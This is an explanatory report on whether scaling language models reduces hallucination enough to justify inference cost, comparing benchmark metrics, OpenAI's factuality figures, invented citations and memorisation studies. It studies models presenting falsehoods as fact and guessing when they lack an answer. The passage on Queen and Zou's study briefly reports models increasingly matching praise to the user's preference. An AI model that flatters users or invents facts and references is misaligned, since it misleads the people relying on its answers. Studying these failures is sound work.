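# Accuracy versus cost in large language models: does scaling reduce hallucination enough to justify the expense of inference?

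## What do accuracy, hallucination and cost per query measure?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn patterns from a very large body of text and answer a question by continuing the text a small piece at a time. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is plausible falsehood presented as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Developers can get more correct answers by making a model larger, letting it work longer on each question, connecting it to web search or training it differently. Most of these methods make each answer more expensive. Whether the gain is worth the money depends on how the gain is measured, and the common measures count different things.

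### How a model is trained and run

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Each sets the strength of a connection in a large network of simple processing units. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, but models of the same size can need different amounts of computing per answer, because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text.

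The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in training general-purpose systems. In the first, pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model predicts what comes next in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make wrong predictions less likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model most of the facts it can later produce from memory.

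After pretraining, developers train the model further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, and penalises others. This post-training needs less computing than pretraining and does more to shape behaviour than to add knowledge. In particular, it affects whether a model with no answer guesses or abstains, which means declining to answer or writing that it does not know.

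Inference means running a trained model to answer queries. A developer pays once to build a leading system from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but inference costs money on every query.

Models read and write in tokens, and providers bill by them. A token is often a whole word or a fragment of one, such as "un-", "break" or "able" (Garland and Heneghan, 2026, *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*). Many current models also write reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering. According to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these, depending on the problem. The customer does not see them but pays for them as output. In the guide's sample request, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens, so the visible answer made up about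 a seventh of the billed output.

"Scaling" used to mean pretraining a larger model on more text with more computing. It now also means using more computing when the model answers a query. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Evidence that one kind of scaling reduces false statements does not show whether the other does.

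### Errors of recall and errors of faithfulness

The word hallucination covers two kinds of error with different causes. An error of recall, or factuality hallucination, is a statement that conflicts with real-world facts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of the field, links these errors to how a model captures, stores and expresses factual knowledge. An error of faithfulness is a statement that conflicts with the user's prompt or a document the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the FDA, the US drug regulator, rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the article being summarized says the FDA approved it in 2019.

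A summary can be both unfaithful to its source and factually wrong, but these are separate failures. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. Researchers have not settled on one set of terms, and their categories overlap, so two studies of "hallucination" may have counted different events.

The argument about scale mainly concerns recall, because a model with more parameters could plausibly store more facts. Storing more facts would not obviously prevent an unfaithful summary, since the model already had the right information in its input. Faithfulness becomes important again when a model answers from web pages instead of from memory.

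### How AA-Omniscience tests recall

A test of recall has to prevent models from getting the right answer by other means. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describe such a test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The benchmark, released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or revised ambiguous ones. Trial runs on models from many laboratories helped keep the questions difficult. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number.

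The models get no web search, no documents and no other tools. Their instructions ask for the bare answer, and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A second model then compares each response with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct.
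- "25" is partially correct, since it is accurate but lacks the required detail.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- A reply that the model is not certain without checking a source counts as not attempted.

The grading counts a few answers as incorrect that a reader might call incomplete, but it doesn't penalize a hedged guess as a wrong answer. On a question about a release of the software library NumPy, the grader's instructions mark "1.5" as incorrect because the reference answer is "1.5.0". Another sample response begins with an admission of not knowing who devised a certain thought experiment, then names two philosophers as possibilities, one of them correct. That response counts as not attempted.

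Let c, p, i and a stand for the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, and N for all of them together. Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- accuracy = c / N
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The denominator of the hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give the right one. Someone who wants to know how many wrong answers the model gave in all needs the wrong-answer share, i / N. Since p + i + a is the same as N − c, one can work it out from the published figures:

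- wrong-answer share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis originally called the net score the Omniscience Index and has since revised the questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. The formulas are the same, but the company removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones, and warns that scores are not directly comparable with those from the first version. The best accuracy on the new set is 68%, according to the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

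### A worked example from November 2025

The launch results are out of date, but they show how far the measures can diverge. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy of any model tested, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. It failed to answer 61% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much cheaper model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It failed to answer 84% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22% of all questions. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives Haiku's hallucination rate as both 26% and 28%. The paper gives 26%, and using 28% would raise the share of wrong answers only to about 24%.

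| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% | 16% |
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Wrong-answer share | 49% | 22% |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 12% | 62% |
| Net score | −10 | −6 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all answers graded right or wrong | 56% | 58% |

The first two rows are published figures, and the rest are calculated from them. Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, yet it answered fewer than half as many questions correctly. Its rate was low because it declined to answer most of the questions it could not get right. The bottom row covers only the answers that the grader marked plainly right or plainly wrong. A little over half of these were wrong for both models, so it would be hard to tell from them alone which model had the low hallucination rate.

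The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gives no more wrong answers than before. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 30. Its hallucination rate is 30 out of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, it still gives 30 wrong answers, but the rate is now 30 out of 40, or 75%. A comparison of two models' hallucination rates therefore needs to include their accuracy.

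The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. A rate of 81% therefore does not mean that 81% of a chatbot's answers are false. Even on this benchmark, whose questions are meant for experts, the figure was 49%. If a user asked easier questions and the model answered 95% of them correctly, then guessed wrongly on 81% of the rest, about 4 answers in 100 would be false. This estimate assumes that the model is as prone to guess on easier questions, and Jackson and colleagues caution that their sorting of models into more and less reliable ones may not hold for question sets of different difficulty. Everyday use also differs from the benchmark because users seldom tell a model that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one, and many have web search switched on.

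The net score avoids some of these problems because it is calculated over all questions. However, a model that refused every question would score zero, which at launch would have placed it fourth among 36 models. Even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. The score also depends on a value judgement about how heavily to penalise errors. One wrong answer cancels one right answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely right than wrong. Jackson and colleagues mention that a later version could subtract half a point for an error instead. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0.

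### Price per token, cost per task, energy per query

Expense also has several similar but distinct measures. Price per token is what a provider charges for each unit of text, usually quoted per million tokens and higher for output than for input. Cost per task is the total charge for completing one task, including all tokens, even those used for reasoning, and any extra fees, such as those for web searches. Energy per query is the electricity used to serve one request, measured in watt-hours.

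A model with a low price per token can still have a high cost per task. OpenAI's rate card for business customers lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, whatever the level of reasoning. At those prices, the sample request above, with its 75 input tokens, would cost about 1.2 cents, or about 0.2 cents without the reasoning tokens. Energy use varies with the work done in much the same way. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates, gives 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer and 4.7 for a reasoning answer. This difference is one reason Garland and Heneghan object to any single "typical" figure.

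TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI's Greg Brockman thinks customers want to know the price per task, since an expensive model that succeeds at the first attempt may cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries and human corrections. This argument suits OpenAI, which sells the expensive model. Retries and corrections do belong in the cost per task, but they only account for errors that somebody notices.

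Whether scaling is worth its expense depends on two questions. The first is how much more a user pays for a larger model, longer reasoning, a web search or a model trained to guess less, and how many wrong answers each of these removes. Benchmarks and price lists can largely answer that. They are of little help with the second question, which is how much harm an error does to the person who relies on it. A wrong dose that no one checks may do far more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz. An abstention has a downside too, if only the time it takes to look the answer up elsewhere.

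## How much has factual accuracy improved from one generation to the next?

The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 54 in autumn 2026, although Artificial Analysis had removed the easiest questions in between. OpenAI reports that recent GPT models make between a quarter and two-thirds fewer false claims than the models they replaced. Both results point to a large improvement, but it is hard to measure with a single number because no test of factual accuracy has stayed in regular use from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Developers drop a test once models do well on it, replace it with one chosen to be difficult, and often run the new test themselves. Percentages from a 2023 test and a 2026 test are usually not on the same scale, so the most trustworthy comparisons are those in which one evaluator put the same questions to both models under the same conditions.

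### From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5

For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Declining to answer counted as truthful, so the score measured how well a model avoided falsehoods, not how much it knew. The questions have been online since 2021, so later models may have been trained on them, which is a good reason not to compare their scores with the original 58%.

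OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's internal factual questions, which its staff had designed to induce errors. Pretraining, the stage that gives a model its facts, left GPT-4 only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. Most of the gain on that test came from post-training.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024, is closer to a test of recall. It has 4,326 short questions with one answer each, and models answer them without web search. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* quotes the last two from GPT-5's system card, the safety and testing document published with the model. OpenAI calls the share of wrong answers the hallucination rate or error rate.

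| Model | Released | Accuracy | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38% | 62% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 62.5% | 37% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 24% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 22% | 26% |

GPT-4o attempted almost every question. The reasoning model o1 answered 9 more in every 100 correctly than GPT-4o did and abstained on another 9, so its share of wrong answers was 18 percentage points lower. GPT-4.5 hardly ever abstained and gave fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly.

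Part of the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may come from how OpenAI chose the questions, since it mostly kept those that its own earlier models had answered wrongly. Suppose two models each know half of a set of facts, and the two halves are independent of each other. If an examiner keeps only the questions that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%. The effect is smaller in practice, because test-makers filter less strictly and models that learn from similar text tend to miss similar questions. But a test built from a model's mistakes still makes that model look worse than its successors, even if the successors know no more. Most benchmarks in this field use some filter of this kind.

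Progress also went into reverse once. PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test with questions about public figures, and the system card for o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reported these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate, as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

If these figures are shares of all questions, as they appear to be, o1 declined to answer about 37% of the time and o3 only about 8%. o3 gave more right answers than o1 but also twice as many wrong ones, which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall. Measured by accuracy alone, o3 is a clear improvement over o1, but that measure leaves out the increase in wrong answers.

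### OpenAI's figures since GPT-5

The last two rows of the SimpleQA table show the opposite change. When gpt-5-thinking-mini replaced o4-mini as OpenAI's small reasoning model, accuracy fell by two percentage points and the share of wrong answers fell from 75% to 26%. The newer model abstained on 52% of the questions, compared with 1% for the older one. On the net score used for AA-Omniscience, that would be a move from −51 to −4 with no gain in knowledge.

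Few people ask a chatbot trivia with web search switched off, so for GPT-5's system card, OpenAI also tested models on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing enabled. It used another model to look for factual errors in the responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the results for gpt-5-thinking and its predecessor, o3, and for gpt-5-main and its predecessor, GPT-4o.

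| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that were incorrect | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |

The share of incorrect claims fell by 65% between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, and by 26% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. The share of responses with a major error fell further, by 78% and 44%. The bottom row matters because a model can reduce its false claims by claiming less. That explains little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement, since it made nearly as many correct claims per response as o3. The result for gpt-5-main is more mixed, since it made 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o. All four models could look things up, so the chart measures how well the whole system answered and doesn't show how much the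 model itself remembered.

Most published figures for the models that followed are relative. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. On difficult conversations that had been flagged for factual errors, it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims. A relative figure has limited use for a hospital or a law firm, because 52.5% fewer could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%. The flagged conversations also raise the selection problem again, because they were included after an earlier answer went wrong. The older model therefore starts from a high error rate that is a poor guide to the accuracy of its ordinary answers.

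GPT-6 Astra, announced on September 3, 2026, came with absolute figures, but they would not stay still. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced them through archived copies of the announcement:

| Version of the announcement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| First published, September 3 | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| Republished, later that day | 2% | 9.4% |
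| September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That could explain small differences between models, but a rate of 4.2% is itself only a few percentage points. The gap between the two models was about the same in both versions, 8 points or 7.4, so Astra probably makes far fewer of these errors than Sol, but it is much less certain whether its own rate is 2% or 4%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that Astra's system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. OpenAI also notes that its scores are the maximum at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who pays for less reasoning may get a less accurate model than the one announced.

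Results from different tests can't be treated as one series. On the ChatGPT traffic test of August 2025, o3 had an incorrect-claim rate of 12.7% and gpt-5-thinking had one of 4.5%. On the internal test of September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 12.2% and GPT-6 Astra had one of 4.2%. Read as one series, these figures would mean that OpenAI lost almost everything it had gained with GPT-5 and then regained it a year later. More likely, the second test is harder or counts errors differently. Deliberately hard tests such as HalluHard, a benchmark of long and difficult conversations, can produce far higher rates than either of these tests, even for models with web search. Only the ratios within each test can be compared, and in both tests the older model's error rate was about three times the newer model's.

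GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertises "a significant step up on factuality" and standard prices 50% lower than the previous Terra model's. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations and user-flagged cases under separate headings, which is sensible because the two kinds of sample behave differently. If the advertised improvement holds up in customers' own use, accuracy will have risen between generations while the price per token fell. Customers who compare only the models on sale today will miss that kind of gain, because at any one time the more accurate model usually costs more.

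### The leading models on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience avoids one weakness of the system cards because Artificial Analysis builds no competing models and asks every model the same questions. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, and none of the three scored far above zero. On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46.

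The evaluator highlights only some of the measures for each model, but the rest follow from the definitions. With the net score written as a fraction s and the hallucination rate as h:

- accuracy = (s + h) / (1 + h)

For Gemini 4 Carbon, with s = 0.54 and h = 0.11, that gives an accuracy of about 59%. In the table, "about" marks figures calculated this way.

| | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
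|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | First, November 2025 | 1.1, autumn 2026 | 1.1, autumn 2026 |
| Accuracy | about 36% | about 59% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | 11% | about 69% |
| Wrong-answer share | about 31% | about 5% | about 22% |
| Net score | 4.8 | 54 | 46 |

The top-ranked model of 2025 answered roughly 31% of questions incorrectly, and the top-ranked model of 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, about 5%. This is the most striking improvement in these records, but only part of it comes from greater knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon also declines most of the questions it cannot answer, a behavior Google had begun to introduce between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

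Claude Fable 5.1 reached nearly the same net score with the highest accuracy of any model on the list but a high hallucination rate. When it doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer instead of declining more than two-thirds of the time. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% at the benchmark's launch, when it answered 39% of all questions correctly and 49% wrongly. Fable's hallucination rate is only about 12 points lower, but its share of wrong answers is less than half of GPT-5's because there are far fewer questions it can't answer correctly. Greater knowledge therefore reduces false statements even in a model that still usually guesses when it lacks the answer.

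Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. Its net score is outside the top three, so it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly. It is very cautious, and someone who needs answers more than they need to avoid errors would do better with Carbon or Fable.

The difference between 4.8 and 54 is not a reliable measure of progress. Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the first version because the easiest questions were removed. The newest models were presumably getting those questions right, so removing them should make the improvement look smaller than it was. But trial runs on the models of 2025 had helped to keep the original questions difficult, which would have lowered those models' scores in particular and made the improvement look larger. Nobody has published an estimate of how far the two effects cancel out. A gap of nearly 50 points on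 a scale from −100 to 100 is too wide for either effect to explain away easily, though I would not rely on the exact figure.

Leaked questions could explain some of the improvement, since Jackson and colleagues published a tenth of the original set. If developers had trained on the public questions, their models should do better on those than on the private ones. When version 1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models and found that they did 0.2 points worse on the public questions on average, and that the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to account for the gains.

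### Invented references and other known weaknesses

One way to avoid the problem of changing tests is to repeat an old experiment on new models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, did this for 50 widely cited findings about language models, from invented references to flattery and cultural bias. They ran the same set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend line to each effect by the models' release dates. They counted a finding as "expired" if the fitted effect at the end of September 2026 was a fifth or less of the effect in the original paper.

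By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted, and three had grown stronger, including the tendency to match praise to the user's preference. The expired findings are mostly capability failures, such as miscounting letters, missing a fact in the middle of a long document, or giving up a correct answer when the user objects.

Invented references are the case most directly relevant to hallucination. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, although some other models still do. If the effect is the share of invented references, a fitted rate of 11% would already count as "expired", even though a bibliography with one fake in nine entries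 is too unreliable to use. The two recent models appear to be well below that rate, but the "expired" label alone does not guarantee it.

Hallucinations about niche subjects and invented names of software packages are on the list of findings that have weakened but not expired. This fits the results on AA-Omniscience, where the questions are also specialised and the most knowledgeable model still gets about 22% of them wrong. Models have nearly stopped making some conspicuous errors, but they still make errors about obscure facts, though less often than before.

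*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский's Russian press report on the study, gives the average life of an effect as about 16 months. This is not a half-life, because it covers only the nearly half of the findings that expired and excludes those that still hold and may last for years. About 60% of the weaknesses are still noticeable in new models two years after publication, according to the same report. Lifespans vary widely. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic within about six weeks of the first description of the problem, while one racial stereotype lasted for more than three years. It is therefore worth checking a two-year-old claim about what language models get wrong on a current model before repeating or dismissing it.

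Lower error rates in new models have not yet reduced the total number of errors. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found that invented citations rose sharply after language models spread. Yin conservatively estimated that 146,932 of them entered the literature in 2025. The rise was sharpest in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the invented citations.

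This is consistent with the Stanford result. Yin's count stops in 2025, before the release of the two models that did so well on the old prompts, and researchers do not all use the newest model or pay for the best one. Volume also matters, because if the error rate falls by 90% while people generate twenty times as many references, the number of fake ones doubles. The rate matters most to a user deciding which model to pay for, but a journal editor has to deal with the total.

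### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

The tests discussed so far score a model on how often it is right, usually from one attempt per question. A business that runs the same kind of query thousands of times also needs to know whether a model that was right once will be right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this, built by Google DeepMind researchers, and reports results for 18 models. The exam has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related versions. Most people would find them easy. They include counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, doing basic arithmetic, following a simple formatting rule and using physical common sense.

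The researchers score each family in two ways. The lenient score gives credit if the model succeeds at least once, and the strict score only if it succeeds consistently across repeated runs and the related versions. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. All five reached 100% on the lenient score, but they averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Independent errors would produce a drop of about this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time on each attempt would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

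*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even Astra failed at least one question in about one of every thirteen families of easy questions.

The exam measures factual recall less directly than its headline scores might suggest. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a user who types questions and reads text would run into fewer of these failures. Between May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. The prompts are therefore easy for people but not a fair sample of easy questions, and the failure rate on everyday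 requests is probably lower. The exam dates from November 2026 and has no earlier scores for comparison, so it cannot show whether consistency has improved as fast as accuracy.

Current models differ much more on the strict score than on the lenient one. The model with the largest gap between the two scores solved nearly 99% of the families at least once but only 18.6% consistently. A buyer who tried each question once or twice before choosing a model could easily miss a gap that large.

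## Do larger models know more facts, and at what rate?

Studies that isolate the effect of size find that larger models know more facts, but that each further gain takes a bigger increase in parameters than the one before. In the largest study, of 93 models, accuracy on a test of mostly obscure facts rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. The gains since GPT-3 do not show what size contributes, because developers change the training text and post-training along with size in each generation. The studies that isolate size measure what a model can recall, but whether a larger model also makes fewer false statements depends on what it does when it cannot recall the answer.

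### Why facts take up room

A model can multiply two numbers it has never seen together because it can learn a method that works for all numbers, but no method gives the year a particular museum opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) estimates that picking out a founding year from the roughly 500 between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, or nine yes-or-no answers. A good guess at the era would reduce that a little, and the parameters have to store the rest.

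Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store per parameter. They invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models on nothing else. Because they knew how the facts were generated, they could calculate how much information a model must contain to reproduce them. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter. A birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, so storing it takes roughly eight parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain.

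Morris and colleagues later used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is why the usual range is 2 to 4. Lu and colleagues also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024).

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the proportional relationship. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 random facts and found that the width needed to memorise them all grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Storing facts would then take far fewer parameters than earlier work suggested. But this result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each word or name and grew with the data until it made up 99% of all parameters. With every parameter counted, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per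 parameter, close to the older figure. Each fact could appear up to 40,000 times in training, so extra repetition does not seem to raise the limit much above 2. Basareh and colleagues also found that facts which follow a rule, such as "if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling", needed a smaller network than random ones, as one would expect if a fact takes up room only to the extent that the model can't derive it.

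Compressing a trained model can make it lose facts. Providers often store each parameter with fewer digits to save memory. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce how much a model could know, but using 4 bits cut its capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

### Why rare facts are lost first

A model can hold two bits per parameter under ideal conditions, but ordinary training text is far from ideal. Allen-Zhu and Li's models held only 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times instead of 1,000. When they were trained on seven parts useless text to one part useful text, their capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times.

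One explanation for why larger models recall more facts is interference. A network has far fewer independent directions than facts to represent, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one also picks up noise from the others. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of recall on this idea. In that account, frequent repetition gives a fact a stronger signal, and a larger model has less noise. Even a small model can therefore recall a common fact, but recalling a rare one may require a very large model.

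In a 2023 study of real training text, Kandpal and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on a question was strongly correlated with the number of training documents that mention the subject. Within the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size.

Whether a model knows a fact seems to depend on how often that particular fact appears in its training data, not on how famous the subject is. A famous bridge appears in thousands of documents, but few of them mention when it opened. For the best-known places and institutions in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%.

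### A formula for recall

Smith and colleagues turned the two influences, size and frequency, into a formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "health" to "biometric voter registration", and put the resulting 8,913 references through an automated checker. It compared title, authors, year, journal and identifier with online catalogues. The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The formula is:

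quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- Quality runs from 0 to 1. It is the product of two scores, one for how well the details match a real publication and one for how relevant that publication is to the topic.
- P is the number of parameters, in billions.
- S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. It stands in for how often the topic appears in the training text, which developers do not disclose.
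- α = 1.48 and β = 0.46 are the weights of size and frequency, and γ = −5.19 sets the starting level.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

These coefficients give the following predictions:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
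| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

A model with 70 billion parameters does about as well on the small topic as one with 8 billion does on the large topic. In general, a model needs about twice the parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the literature.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Within a single model family, size explains 74% to 94% of the variation in average quality, but a good fit is easy to get with only three to six models per family. Much of the remaining variation comes from how developers trained their models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05, respectively.

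That gap is larger than the usual effect of a tenfold increase in size. In three of the four families, average quality rose by 0.22 to 0.24 for each tenfold increase in parameters. At a rate of 0.23, each gain of 0.1 requires 10^(0.1/0.23), or about 2.7, times as many parameters. Starting from 70 billion parameters, a developer would need about 190 billion for the first gain and over 500 billion for the second, and each larger model would cost more to run.

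Larger models also recalled more obscure papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations at 8 billion parameters and 806 at 405 billion. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters produced 215 references, of which only 22 were verifiable. Eight of its nine references in political science were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

Even the largest model with a known size was weak on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works in the catalogue. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic, while the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are so far beyond the range of the data that they show little more than that adding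 parameters is a poor way to improve accuracy on subjects few people have written about.

The study covers only one kind of fact, references, in English and with one prompt. References have a fixed format and may be unusually common in training text, so the coefficients probably do not apply to other facts, such as drug doses. Smith also co-founded the company that makes the checker. The other four authors validated the checker, which agreed with human reviewers on 94% of ratings and never accepted an invented reference as real. Its mistakes were rejections of real papers, which would make the scores too low.

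### Li's test of obscure facts

Li's test covers a wider range of facts. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from facts that almost any model can recall to the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Six models of increasing size define the tiers. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Questions that none of the six could answer form the seventh tier. Wrong answers and refusals both score zero, so the result is plain accuracy.

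Li ran the test on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Across 93 of them, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, which accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Accuracy rose by an average of 15.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, so doubling a model adds about 5 points, and adding 10 points takes about 4.3 times the parameters.

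The gain varies widely around this average from tier to tier. A tenfold increase in model size adds about 7 points on the easiest tier, 30 on the fourth and 2 on the hardest. A larger model helps little with well-known facts, because small models already recall them, or with the most obscure facts, because even the largest open models rarely do.

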